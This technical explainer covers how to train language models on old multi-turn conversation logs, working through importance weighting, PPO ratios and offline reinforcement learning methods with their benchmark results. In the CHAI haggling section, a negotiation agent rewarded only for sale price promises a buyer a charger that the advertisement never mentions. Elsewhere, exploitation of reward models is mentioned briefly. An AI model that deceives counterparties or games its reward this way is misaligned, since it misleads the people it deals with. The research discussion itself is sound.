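In the "are you sure?" example, the old model's answers are wrong 60% of the time and the new policy's only 20%. Prefixes with a wrong answer therefore get an average weight of 0.2/0.6, or 1/3, and those with a right answer get 0.8/0.4, or 2:

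| Rule | Score on β's prefixes | Score after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Always revise | 0.6 | 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 |
| Always keep | 0.4 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 |

The weighted scores are exactly the ones the policy would earn on its own prefixes, so training now picks the right rule.

Weighting every turn in this way recovers the true objective from old prefixes:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_h^{\beta}}\Big[\, w_h(s)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}[\,r(s,y)\,] \Big]$$

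How much reweighting corrects depends on how the trainer computes the gradient. If the trainer treats the weights as constants during each update, only the source of the prefixes changes, and the objective is still single-turn. If the gradient also passes through the weights, early replies get credit for what follows. Suppose β once asked about allergies and the next menu scored well. Making that question more likely raises the weight of the prefix that contains it, so the update pushes the new model towards asking. Reweighting can therefore correct both defects of static-prefix training, but it can only credit early replies that appear in the log.

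### How much data survives

Unequal weights waste data, because a few heavily weighted conversations dominate the average. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted conversations that would give an equally precise estimate. As a share of the data, it is about

$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}$$

If the weights in the "are you sure?" example are exactly 2 and 1/3, the share is 60%, which is a small loss. But the weights multiply over turns. With five independent turns of this kind, the share falls to about 8%, and with ten, to 0.6%.

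The problem is much worse for real replies, because the weight is a product over every token. Suppose the old assistant turns total 600 tokens and the log of the ratio π/β averages −0.02 per token, so the policy assigns a typical token a probability only about 2% lower than β did. Over 600 tokens, the average log-weight is −12, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.000006.

Nearly all the prefixes then count for almost nothing, and a few very rare ones have to make up the difference, because the weights always average 1 under β. If the log-weights follow a normal distribution, that average forces their variance to be twice the size of their mean, and the effective share is e to the power of minus the variance. For 600 tokens of old text, this gives:

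| Average log-ratio per token | Typical weight | Effective share of the data | Effective conversations per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0005 | 0.74 | 55% | 550,000 |
| −0.001 | 0.55 | 30% | 300,000 |
| −0.0033 | 0.14 | 2% | 18,000 |
| −0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0006% | 6 |
| −0.02 | 0.000006 | 0.000000004% | Fewer than 1 |

In the third row, the log-weights have a variance of 4. Keeping even 2% of the data requires the two models to differ by no more than about a third of a percent per token. Models from different companies, or several generations apart, are very unlikely to be that close.

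*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) calls this exponential growth the "curse of horizon". A standard refinement, dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights, often reduces the variance, but the paper says the exponential dependence on length is unavoidable in general. Capping the weights also reduces the variance, but if nearly every weight is close to zero, the cap mainly shrinks the weights of the few prefixes that provide most of the correction.

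### The old model's probabilities are often missing

The formula also needs β's probability for every stored turn. A log such as WildChat contains the old models' text but not the probabilities they assigned to it, and outsiders can't run those models to recover them.

Even Anthropic would have had trouble reweighting its own 2022 data, because crowdworkers, and in some rounds a reward model, selected which replies entered the log. The denominator of each weight has to include the probability that the reply was selected, which can't be read directly from any language model.

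A trainer could fit a stand-in for β by fine-tuning a public model on the logged replies, much as Rafailov and colleagues did to get a reference model for DPO. But errors in the stand-in multiply across tokens too. If its natural-log probabilities are consistently off by 0.02 per token, the weight of a 600-token prefix is wrong by a factor of about 160,000.

One way around the missing probabilities is a loss that doesn't contain β. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and train the model to match that policy's probabilities directly, by minimising

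$$\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)} - \frac{r(s,y)}{\lambda} + \log Z(s)\right]^2$$

Here Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and Cheng and colleagues estimate it from 24 of the reference model's replies to each prompt. The target for a reply doesn't depend on which model wrote it, so one dataset can combine demonstrations from another model with replies from earlier versions of the policy. Keeping the earlier versions' replies, rather than discarding them, raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four maths benchmarks by 1.87 points.

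Reweighting deals with old replies but not with old prefixes. Cheng and colleagues point out that the data-collecting policy still determines which replies are in the training data. In a multi-turn log, it also determines which prefixes the new model trains on, and the loss does not change how often each prefix appears.

### Earlier attempts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, Doina Precup and colleagues addressed this problem in 2000 with per-decision weights, which multiply each reward only by the ratios of the actions up to and including the one that earned it. The ratio at turn 10 then adds no noise to a reward at turn 2. The weights w_h(s) already have this form, so they are still noisiest at late turns.

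Off-PAC, the algorithm introduced in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Degris, White and Sutton, 2012), avoids the long product by applying a ratio only to the current action and leaving the states weighted as they occur in the data. It also omits a part of the gradient that is hard to estimate from off-policy data. In the terms used here, it trains for long-run value from β's prefixes.

The paper first offered a general justification for this, but an erratum restricts the theory to policies with separate parameters for each state. Language models don't meet that condition, so the weighting of the states matters for them.

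Imani and colleagues showed what can go wrong in their example where the policy can't tell apart two states that need different actions. The policy starts near the optimum and reaches the first state nine times as often as the second, but the data contains the second three times as often as the first. Off-PAC's update therefore shifts the policy towards the action that suits the second state. This makes the route to the first state less valuable, so the policy gradually stops taking it and ends up worse than it began.

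Their remedy is called an emphatic weighting. It gives each state a weight m based on its own share of the data and on how often the policy would arrive there from other weighted states:

$$m(s') = d^{\beta}(s')\,i(s') + \sum_s m(s)\,P_{\pi}(s \to s')$$

P_π(s → s′) is the probability that the policy moves from s to s′, and i(s) is the "interest" in state s, which the designer chooses. The full version also discounts later states. Graves and colleagues note that the calculation runs backwards in time, since a state's weight depends on the states that lead to it.

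For an assistant that will handle conversations from the start, the natural choice is an interest of 1 in opening messages and 0 everywhere else. Imani and colleagues estimate the weighting step by step, multiplying the previous estimate by the latest action's ratio and adding the interest in the new state. With interest only in openings, the estimate after two assistant turns is the product of their two ratios, which is w_h(s) again, so an emphatic weighting has the same variance problem in a conversation. A setting in their method moves the weighting gradually from the full version back to Off-PAC's, which reduces noise but loses some of the correction.

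### Ratios over states

Liu, Tang and colleagues found a way to reduce the variance while keeping the correction. They compare how often the two policies visit each state, instead of multiplying the action ratios along the whole path. In their example, the states form a circle, and one policy tends to move clockwise while the other tends equally strongly to move counterclockwise. After many steps, the product of action ratios varies enormously. But both policies spend equal time in every state, so the correct ratio for each state is exactly 1.

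They estimate the ratio from a consistency condition. The ratio for a state must equal the average, over the ways β reached it, of the previous state's ratio times the action's ratio:

$$w(s') = \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\!\left[\, w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} \;\middle|\; s' \right]$$

The estimator searches for a function w that satisfies this condition everywhere, while an opposing function searches for states where it fails. DualDICE, a method from 2019, estimates such ratios without needing β's probabilities. (DMPO, an offline method for language agents, builds a constraint on these state frequencies into its training objective instead.)

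Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to training in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction*. They constructed a small problem in which Off-PAC's gradient is zero for every policy it can represent, even with perfect knowledge of long-run values. Reweighting the states makes the gradient point to the best policy.

They then compared the two methods on fixed datasets from two simulators. In one, the policy balances a pole on a cart, and the data came from 500 attempts by a policy that moved at random. In the other, it chooses drug treatments for simulated HIV patients, and the data came from 1,000 courses of treatment under a mediocre policy. Averaged over ten runs, the corrected method consistently finished ahead on both tasks. On the HIV task, Off-PAC barely improved on the policy that collected the data. The methods performed similarly at first, and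 the gap grew as training moved the policy away from the data, as expected under covariate shift.

This is good evidence that correcting the state distribution can matter a lot. But a simulated patient's state is six numbers, and many different treatment histories can lead to nearly the same six.

A transcript has only one history, because the earlier turns are part of the state. The average in the consistency condition then contains a single case, and the condition reduces to

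$$w(s') = w(s)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\beta(y \mid s)}$$

Applying this turn by turn gives back the original product. Liu, Tang and colleagues describe their method as averaging the path weights over all the paths that lead to a state. When only one path leads there, averaging leaves its weight unchanged.

A trainer could recover some of the saving by basing each conversation's weight on a summary of its prefix instead of the exact words. The weights of 2 and 1/3, for example, depend only on whether the answer was right. To estimate such weights, the trainer could have the policy answer the same opening questions again, have a grader count the wrong answers, and weight the stored conversations to match the policy's proportions of right and wrong answers. This avoids the product over tokens and doesn't need β's probabilities.

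However, the summary has to capture everything relevant. If the old model's wrong answers contain obvious slips and the new policy's contain subtle ones, matching the proportion of wrong answers still gives the wrong training signal. The method also becomes harder after the first assistant turn, because counting how often the policy reaches each kind of prefix would require new conversations with users. If the user's next message is always "are you sure?", the trainer has no reason to reweight, because they can put the new policy's answers in the prefix. Summary weights make more sense when the trainer wants to keep real users' reactions to the old answers.

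### PPO's ratio starts too late

PPO and GRPO already use importance ratios, so it is easy to assume that they correct for old conversations. They don't. The ratio ρ_t is the probability of the reply's t-th token under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that generated the reply. It corrects the choice of that one token, given everything before it. For token t of the reply at turn h, the exact weight would be

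$$\underbrace{w_h(s)}_{\text{earlier assistant turns}} \times \underbrace{\rho_1 \rho_2 \cdots \rho_{t-1}}_{\text{earlier tokens in this reply}} \times \underbrace{\rho_t}_{\text{this token}}$$

PPO keeps only the last factor. Ignoring the middle factor does little harm when the reply is fresh, because that factor is then close to 1, but the first factor may be far from 1 however fresh the reply is.

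Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, derive the product of the last two factors and call it the prefix importance ratio. Their "prefix" is the earlier part of the same reply. They treat the user's prompt as given, so an old conversation would be part of the prompt, and even their exact formula would not correct for it.

Their results still show how an exact product behaves in language model training. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems using replies that were 64 to 79 updates old, and tried several ways of weighting each token. MinPRO, the method they propose, multiplies the token's own ratio by the smallest ratio among the earlier tokens of the reply. The scores are average accuracies over seven maths benchmarks:

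| Weight on each token | Score |
|---|---|
| The token's own ratio (CISPO) | 56.6 |
| Own ratio times the smallest earlier ratio (MinPRO) | 58.3 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios so far | 57.3 |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios so far | 54.0 |
| Full product of the ratios so far | 52.7 |

All five runs limited the weights in the same way. The full product, which is the correct weight in theory, did about four points worse than ignoring the earlier tokens. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the product taking extreme values and to those values tending to fall near the end of long replies, so different parts of a reply get very different updates.

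MinPRO avoids the extremes while still reducing the influence of text the current policy would be unlikely to write. It scored 59.3 with nearly fresh replies and 57.2 with replies more than 250 updates old. The paper reports one score per method, from the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks, so a gain of one or two points over the nearest competitor is tentative.

MinPRO is a heuristic and does not compute the correct weight. The smallest ratio never rises as a reply gets longer, so later tokens still tend to count for less. In a long text it is usually below 1, so MinPRO can reduce the weight of text that is unlikely under the new policy but can rarely increase the weight of text that the new policy makes more likely. Extending it to old conversations would mean taking the minimum over the earlier assistant turns as well. If a different model wrote those turns, almost every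 prefix would probably contain a token that is very unlikely under the new policy, so the minimum would do little to separate useful prefixes from useless ones.

### Old versions of the same model

Much of the recent work on "off-policy" language model training concerns much smaller mismatches than the one in old chat logs:

| Mismatch | What differs | Are β's probabilities available? |
|---|---|---|
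| Training and inference software | The same model, with small numerical differences | Yes, if the software records them |
| Asynchronous lag | The same model, some updates earlier | Yes, if the software records them |
| Old conversations | A different model, perhaps from another company | Often not |

Training is faster when the model is updated while replies are still being generated, but the replies then lag behind the model. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how much lag training can tolerate. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and varied the number of updates per batch of generated replies from 1 to 64. PPO's win rate fell as the number of updates rose, although one and two updates gave similar results. DPO on newly generated pairs was the method most robust to lag, and larger policies tolerated more lag than smaller ones. With little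 lag, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot about 40% faster than ordinary training and matched its quality.

PPO runs at every level of lag followed roughly the same curve of win rate against distance from the starting model, and stale data mainly slowed progress along it. This is reassuring about lag, but all the versions began as the same model and received the same prompts.

The mismatch between training and inference software is smaller still. Developers usually generate replies with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, because a rounding difference can change which parts are used. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared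 several corrections on three such models. On the smallest, the average accuracies over five maths benchmarks were:

| Correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.99 |
| Exact ratio for each token | 32.48 |
| Capped product over the whole reply | 32.28 |
| Cap that depends on the token's probability (CIS) | 34.78 |

CIS, the paper's own method, limits each token's ratio to 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the probability that the training software gives the token. The limit is 1.23 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 3.07 for one with a probability of 0.1. CIS also had the highest average on the other two models, but it scored only 1.3 and 1.6 points above training with no correction.

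Exact ratios were unstable even though both programs ran the same model. Yu and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the error of the gradient estimate. A few tokens with very large ratios made that bound more than twenty times as high as it was without any correction. Yu and colleagues also say that their ratio corrects the next token but not the distribution of the text before it. If rounding differences can cause this much instability one token at a time, a product of ratios over hundreds of tokens from another model is not a promising correction.

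### Reweighting the reward model's data

A reward model has its own mismatch, since it learns from comparisons between an earlier model's replies and then has to score the new policy's. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model partway through, using the original comparisons. Each pair counts according to how likely the current policy is to write both replies:

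$$w(s, y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid s)\,\pi(y_l \mid s)}{\beta(y_w \mid s)\,\beta(y_l \mid s)}$$

This needs no new replies or human judgments. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the policy on 100,000 samples with the current reward model.
2. Retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with the new weights.
3. Continue training the policy, with the KL penalty now measured from the latest policy instead of the original one.

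The method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate at summarisation from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6%, as measured by a larger reward model instead of human judges. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. The gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at three to four points.

It is less clear that the importance weights deserve the credit. To control their variance, Ackermann and colleagues raise the ratios to the power of 0.001, which turns a millionfold difference into one of about 1.4%. Only pairs whose likelihood has changed by an astronomical factor end up with noticeably different weights. They also tested some of the other changes separately, with one run of each:

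| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with the value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for most of the improvement. The second retraining adds three points, but the table doesn't include a run that retrains the reward model with equal weights, so it's unclear whether the weighting itself helped.

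The method also corrects only the replies. The probability of the prompt cancels from the weight because the prompts are the same before and after the policy changes. In a multi-turn conversation, the new policy changes the later prompts too, so the full weight would have to include w_h(s), which brings in the ratios from every earlier assistant turn. Even for single replies, which don't need those ratios, Ackermann and colleagues had to flatten the weight almost to a constant.

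## What can offline reinforcement learning do without new conversations?

Offline reinforcement learning mostly keeps the new policy close enough to an old log for the log to stay relevant, whereas reweighting is meant to make the log resemble the new policy's conversations. Because a log records how each conversation continued after every reply, offline reinforcement learning can repair the single-turn objective. However, it can only limit how far the prefix distribution moves, not correct it, and that limit is a disadvantage when the model that produced the log is weaker than the one being trained.

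### Two shifts in a fixed log

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline problem as finding the policy with the highest return from a fixed set of recorded steps, with no further interaction. In a conversation, each record contains a prefix, a reply, its reward and the user's next message. To beat β, the policy that wrote the recorded replies, a new policy has to reply differently, so training has to estimate what would have followed replies that β never sent. Replying differently shifts the distributions of both replies and prefixes, and the two shifts cause errors at different times.

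The shift in replies does damage during training. Methods that learn long-run values usually rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a reply through the value of the next one:

$$Q(s,y) = r(s,y) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\,[\,Q(s',y')\,]$$

Here s′ is the transcript after the user has answered, which is in the log. But the next reply, y′, comes from the new policy and no user has answered it, so the network has to estimate its value without an observed outcome. The policy then favours the replies whose values the network overestimates, and further training passes the error back to earlier turns. In online training, the policy would send such a reply to a user, and the outcome would show that it was bad. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment with a simulated running robot in which offline performance first rose and then fell sharply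 as training continued, even with more data.

The shift in prefixes causes harm only once the assistant is in use, because training evaluates the policy and the values only on logged prefixes. Measurements on the log therefore will not reveal this harm.

Offline reinforcement learning cannot make up for some gaps in a log. If the log contains no conversations that went well, the policy may be unable to discover any. Levine and colleagues know of no useful condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy.

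### Staying close to the data

The standard remedy is to limit how far the policy may move from β. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still describes this as a common strategy. It keeps the replies within the range where the value estimates are reliable, and it also limits the shift in prefixes. For transcripts, this second effect has an exact formula, because the users' probabilities cancel:

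$$\mathrm{KL}(d_h^{\pi} \,\|\, d_h^{\beta}) = \sum_{i=1}^{h-1} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_i^{\pi}}\big[\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \beta(\cdot \mid s))\,\big]$$

If the policy stays within 0.1 of β on every reply, the prefixes at turn 10 differ by at most 0.9. But 0.1 is a very tight limit, because it allows only about 0.0003 per token over a 300-token reply. The limit also has to hold on the policy's own prefixes, and an offline trainer can only enforce it on β's prefixes.

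The cost depends on how good β is. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form as before, with β in place of the reference model and long-run values in place of rewards:

$$\pi(y \mid s) \propto \beta(y \mid s)\, \exp(Q(s,y)/\lambda)$$

In the dinner example, asking about allergies first was worth 1.3 over the conversation, and sending a menu straight away was worth 1.2. Suppose β asked only 2% of the time:

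| Penalty weight λ | How often the new policy asks |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 13% |
| 0.02 | 75% |

Asking is better every time, but a policy trained with a strong penalty rarely asks, because the old model rarely did. Levine and colleagues warn that every policy close to β may be much worse than the best policy the same data could support.

They also argue that a KL penalty is often the wrong kind of limit on the new policy. If β picked its actions at random, the data would cover every action equally well, but the penalty would still force the new policy to act partly at random. A better limit would forbid actions that β almost never took and leave the policy free to choose among the rest. For language models, this requires a threshold, since β gives nearly every string some probability. One version penalises the total probability that the policy puts on replies whose probability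 under β is below the threshold.

### Close to which model?

The usual KL penalty in preference training doesn't provide this protection, because it anchors the policy to π_ref, which is usually a different model from β. If "distance" means half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' reply probabilities, which runs from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{distance}(\pi, \beta) \;\ge\; \text{distance}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \beta) - \text{distance}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

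If two models word their replies differently, π_ref and β could plausibly be 0.95 apart. A penalty that keeps π within 0.2 of π_ref would then keep π at least 0.75 from β. The penalty still has uses, such as keeping the language fluent and limiting exploitation of the reward model, but it doesn't keep the new model's conversations similar to the logged ones.

A developer could make the two anchors the same by first fine-tuning the new model to imitate the log. The theory would then apply, but the new model would start by learning to write like the old one. Imitation is less of a drawback when the log comes from people who are better at the task than the model is. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes a model that learns from experts' recorded conversations which question to ask next and when to stop asking.

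### Learning long-run values from dialogue logs

Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *CHAI*, trained a seller for online haggling from conversations between pairs of crowdworkers about 6,682 Craigslist advertisements. The reward was the sale price as a share of the list price, with a large penalty if the negotiation failed. The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to imitate the logged conversations.
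2. Train a separate network to estimate Q, the long-run value of each message. Where the Bellman equation needs a next reply, take the best of several that the imitation model proposes.
3. In use, have the imitation model propose five messages, combine them with five possible prices, and choose among the 25 options at random, favouring those with higher values.

Against five simulated buyers, with 200 negotiations each, the results were:

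| Seller | Deals closed | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation model alone | 32.9% | 0.21 |
| Best earlier agent, built on stored sentences | 80.4% | 0.66 |
| CHAI, best of three versions | 88.7% | 0.67 |

Revenue is a share of the list price, and a failed deal counts as zero. The values clearly improved on imitation. CHAI also closed significantly more deals than the earlier agent, but the difference in revenue was not significant. In a study with 16 people, CHAI got higher ratings than the imitation model and one of the earlier agents, although that agent was the weakest of its kind in the simulations. Verma and colleagues note that nothing in the reward makes CHAI truthful. In one of their sample conversations, the seller promises a charger that the advertisement doesn't mention.

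CHAI fixes the problem with the single-turn objective by scoring each message on how the negotiation is expected to end. It still trains on the prefixes in the log, but its proposal step limits how far its own conversations can drift from them. Choosing among five proposals can't make any message more than five times as likely as it was under the imitation model. This limit multiplies with each turn, so after four turns a particular prefix can be up to 625 times as likely.

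Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, avoid generating proposals during training. Their method, ILQL, works token by token and never has to estimate the value of a new reply:

1. Fine-tune one copy of GPT-2 to imitate the log.
2. Train another copy to estimate Q, the value of each next token, and V, the value of the text so far. V is fitted to the better choices in the log instead of the average one.
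3. Lower the estimated values of tokens that don't appear in the data.
4. In use, take the imitation model's probabilities and raise those of tokens with a high Q − V.

The second step uses a lopsided squared error, which weights choices better than V by τ and worse ones by 1 − τ. Suppose a quarter of the logged choices at some point led to a score of 1 and the rest to 0. V is then 0.25, the average, when τ is 0.5, but rises to 0.75 when τ is 0.9 and 0.97 when τ is 0.99. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best logged choice, and Q at earlier points is then calculated as if later choices will be good.

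This matters when the old model β often started well but continued badly. Suppose it sometimes asked about allergies but usually ignored the answer. Asking would have a low average value, so a method that learns β's average values would avoid the question. ILQL can base the question's value on the few conversations in which β used the answer. In a long conversation, however, almost no prefix occurs twice in the log, so the network has to infer the "better choices" by comparing similar prefixes.

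Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on a game in which the model asks questions to identify a hidden picture and loses a point for each turn it needs. Two harder versions also penalise questions that get a yes-or-no answer, or any brief, uninformative one. A simulated partner answered the questions. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Training | Original reward | Yes-or-no penalty | Wider penalty |
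|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate all the data | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Imitate the best data | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Learn β's average values, improve once | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

With the original reward, ILQL did not help, because the human data was already close to optimal. It helped when the goal differed from what the speakers in the log had been trying to do. Most of that gain came from using long-run values at all. ILQL's extra gain over a single improvement step was small in the second column, where each score has a margin of about 0.13, and clearer in the third. A well-tuned CHAI did about as well as ILQL in the second column, but it was more sensitive to its settings and took more than twice as long to reply.

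Like CHAI, ILQL corrects the training objective and relies on an imitation model to limit the shift in prefixes. Relying on imitation did little harm in 2022, when the base model was GPT-2 and people had written the data. Imitating GPT-3.5 would make a current assistant much worse. If the assistant generated the candidate replies itself and used the old log only to estimate their values, its replies might fall outside the range where those estimates are reliable.

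### Weighting conversations by their reward

Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, do without a value network. Let R be the reward for a whole conversation τ. The return of π equals β's average of R multiplied by the importance weight u = π(τ)/β(τ). For any positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u, so if rewards are never negative,

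$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \beta}\Big[\, R(\tau) \sum_{h} \log \pi(y_h \mid s_h) \Big] + \text{constant}$$

The expression in brackets is ordinary fine-tuning on the logged replies, with each reply weighted by its conversation's reward. It does not require probabilities from β.

The two sides are equal when π = β. Any policy that raises the right-hand side above its value at π = β therefore has a higher true return than β, even though it will write its own prefixes when deployed. However, the bound is loose elsewhere; at u = 100, it counts the weight as only 5.6.

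The policy that maximises the bound shows how cautious the method is. If the policy can choose separately at each prefix, its best choice is

$$\pi(y \mid s) \propto \beta(y \mid s)\, Q^{\beta}(s,y)$$

where Q^β is the average final reward when β writes the rest. In the dinner example, this raises the share of conversations that start with a question from 2% to 2.2%. The result also depends on where the reward scale starts. If the trainer subtracted 1.2 from both totals, the same formula would make the policy ask every time.

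Mukherjee and colleagues offer two versions. ReFit uses the rewards as they are. SWiFt compares several conversations on the same task, subtracts their average reward from each conversation's reward, and divides by the spread of the rewards. This usually gives a more useful signal, but some weights become negative and the lower bound no longer holds.

For the test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote conversations about 500 tasks from each of six datasets. The user was a script that asked for a solution, then for deeper thought, then for a final answer. GPT-4o rated each conversation out of 10, and this rating was the training reward. The table gives results on ARC, a set of science exam questions, and CoSQL, which involves database queries:

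| Training | ARC, correct | ARC, rating | CoSQL, correct | CoSQL, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.47 | 20.0% | 5.65 |
| Imitate the highest-rated conversations | 69.9% | 6.67 | 61.7% | 5.28 |
| DPO at each step | 64.0% | 5.46 | 52.5% | 4.37 |
| ReFit | 78.9% | 7.12 | 65.0% | 4.91 |
| SWiFt | 79.9% | 7.19 | 65.0% | 4.87 |

Across six datasets, each tested with and without explicit reasoning, SWiFt had the highest accuracy in seven of 12 tests. Training was meant to raise the rating, but on CoSQL the untrained model had the highest rating. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from learning to state the answer in the expected form. On ARC, GPT-4o judged the untrained model's answers more accurate than those of the model trained with DPO at each step, although the untrained model scored 26 points lower on the automatic check.

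Reward-weighted fine-tuning corrects the single-turn objective by giving an early reply credit for the final result, but it gives every other reply in the conversation the same credit. The prefixes still come from the behavior policy β. The paper's test provides little evidence about training on old logs, because the model being trained had written the conversations itself. Despite the paper's title, the test also can't show whether clarifying questions help, because the scripted user never answers one.

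### Comparing whole conversations

DPO works on two replies to the same prefix because a term that depends on the prefix, Z(s), appears in both and cancels. Two whole conversations share only their opening, so their later terms differ and don't cancel. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a method called DMPO, which penalises differences in how often π and π_ref reach each combination of prefix and reply, instead of differences in their replies at each prefix. The normalising term is then a single constant, which cancels after an adjustment for the conversations' lengths.

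As with importance weights, the users' probabilities drop out of the ratio between the two policies' frequencies. What remains is a DPO loss over two whole conversations, in which the reply at turn t, counting from 0, has the weight

$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^{t}\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

T is the number of replies, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later rewards count. With five replies and γ = 0.9, the replies' weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. Early replies count most because they affect every later prefix.

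The derivation isn't exact for conversations. A policy can't make a late prefix common without also making the shorter prefixes inside it common, so the ideal frequencies in the derivation may be impossible to reach. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and call DMPO a good approximation.

They tested it on simulated shopping (WebShop), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld). The preferred attempts came from experts and the rejected ones from a model that had learned to imitate those experts. Average rewards for Llama-2-7B, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

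| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| DPO with repeated exploration | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |

Most of the gain over imitation came from learning to prefer one attempt to another, which both DMPO and DPO do. In a more direct comparison on noisier data, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten tests, but its average advantage was only about 0.006. It held up better than DPO when the rejected attempts were long. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) still uses DMPO for agents that work in a computer terminal.

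DMPO fixes the single-turn objective by comparing whole attempts. It also constrains the prefix distribution, but pulls it towards that of π_ref rather than that of the data. In these experiments, π_ref had been trained on the experts' attempts, so it resembled the source of half the data. With an old chat log and a newer reference model, the constraint would keep the policy near prefixes that don't appear in the log.

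### Why β's values support one guaranteed step

Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO*, a technical note from Meta, turn the multi-turn problem into a series of single-turn ones. Their application is an assistant that suggests messages for businesses to send to customers, with a reward if the customer, for example, buys something. Each round has three steps:

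1. Deploy the current policy and record its conversations.
2. Train a model to predict, from a prefix and a reply, the reward still to come.
3. Run ordinary single-turn PPO on the recorded prefixes, with that prediction as the reward model.

Standard software can do all of this without sampling two continuations from the same point. REFUEL needs such pairs, which a real customer can't provide.

Each round's guarantee follows from Kakade and Langford's exact formula for the difference between two policies' returns. The formula comes from replacing β with π one turn at a time. Let J_k be the return when π writes the first k replies and β writes the rest, so J_0 is β's return and J_H is π's. The conversations used to compute J_k and J_{k−1} have the same distribution of prefixes at turn k, because π wrote all the earlier replies. They differ only in who writes reply k, and β then finishes both,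 so J_k − J_{k−1} is the average advantage over β of π's replies at turn k.

If π's replies have at least as high an average Q^β as β's at every prefix, none of these differences is negative. Their sum isn't negative either, so π is at least as good as β over the whole conversation. The log is enough to estimate Q^β because it records what happened when β wrote the rest of the conversation.

The guarantee covers only one step because Q^β becomes outdated once π writes the later turns. In the two-turn "are you sure?" example, a policy that starts as β but can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones would learn when to revise in the first step, raising the return from 1.0 to 1.4. Q^β would still assign no extra value to better first answers, because β always revises them. New conversations would show that a right first answer is now worth 2. If the policy then got 80% of its first answers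 right, the return would rise to 1.8.

Evidence from outside dialogue suggests that a single step of improvement can work well. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) found that one limited improvement on β's values beat the published results of repeated methods on a large part of D4RL, a standard set of offline control tasks. They attribute this to errors in the value estimates, which repeated optimisation magnifies. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that one-step methods avoid the worst of these errors because estimating Q^β never requires the value of an unlogged reply. In Snell and colleagues' results, however, ILQL's repeated improvement did better than a single step.

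The theorem's condition has to hold on prefixes from π, but PPO trains on prefixes from β. The theorem also assumes accurate values. In a version that allows for errors, the guaranteed improvement at each prefix falls by twice the largest error in Q, which may be large for replies β never gave. For this reason, Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues suggest collecting more varied data, for instance by prompting the model to change its tone, and they penalize KL divergence from the policy that wrote the conversations. Their note reports no experiments, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

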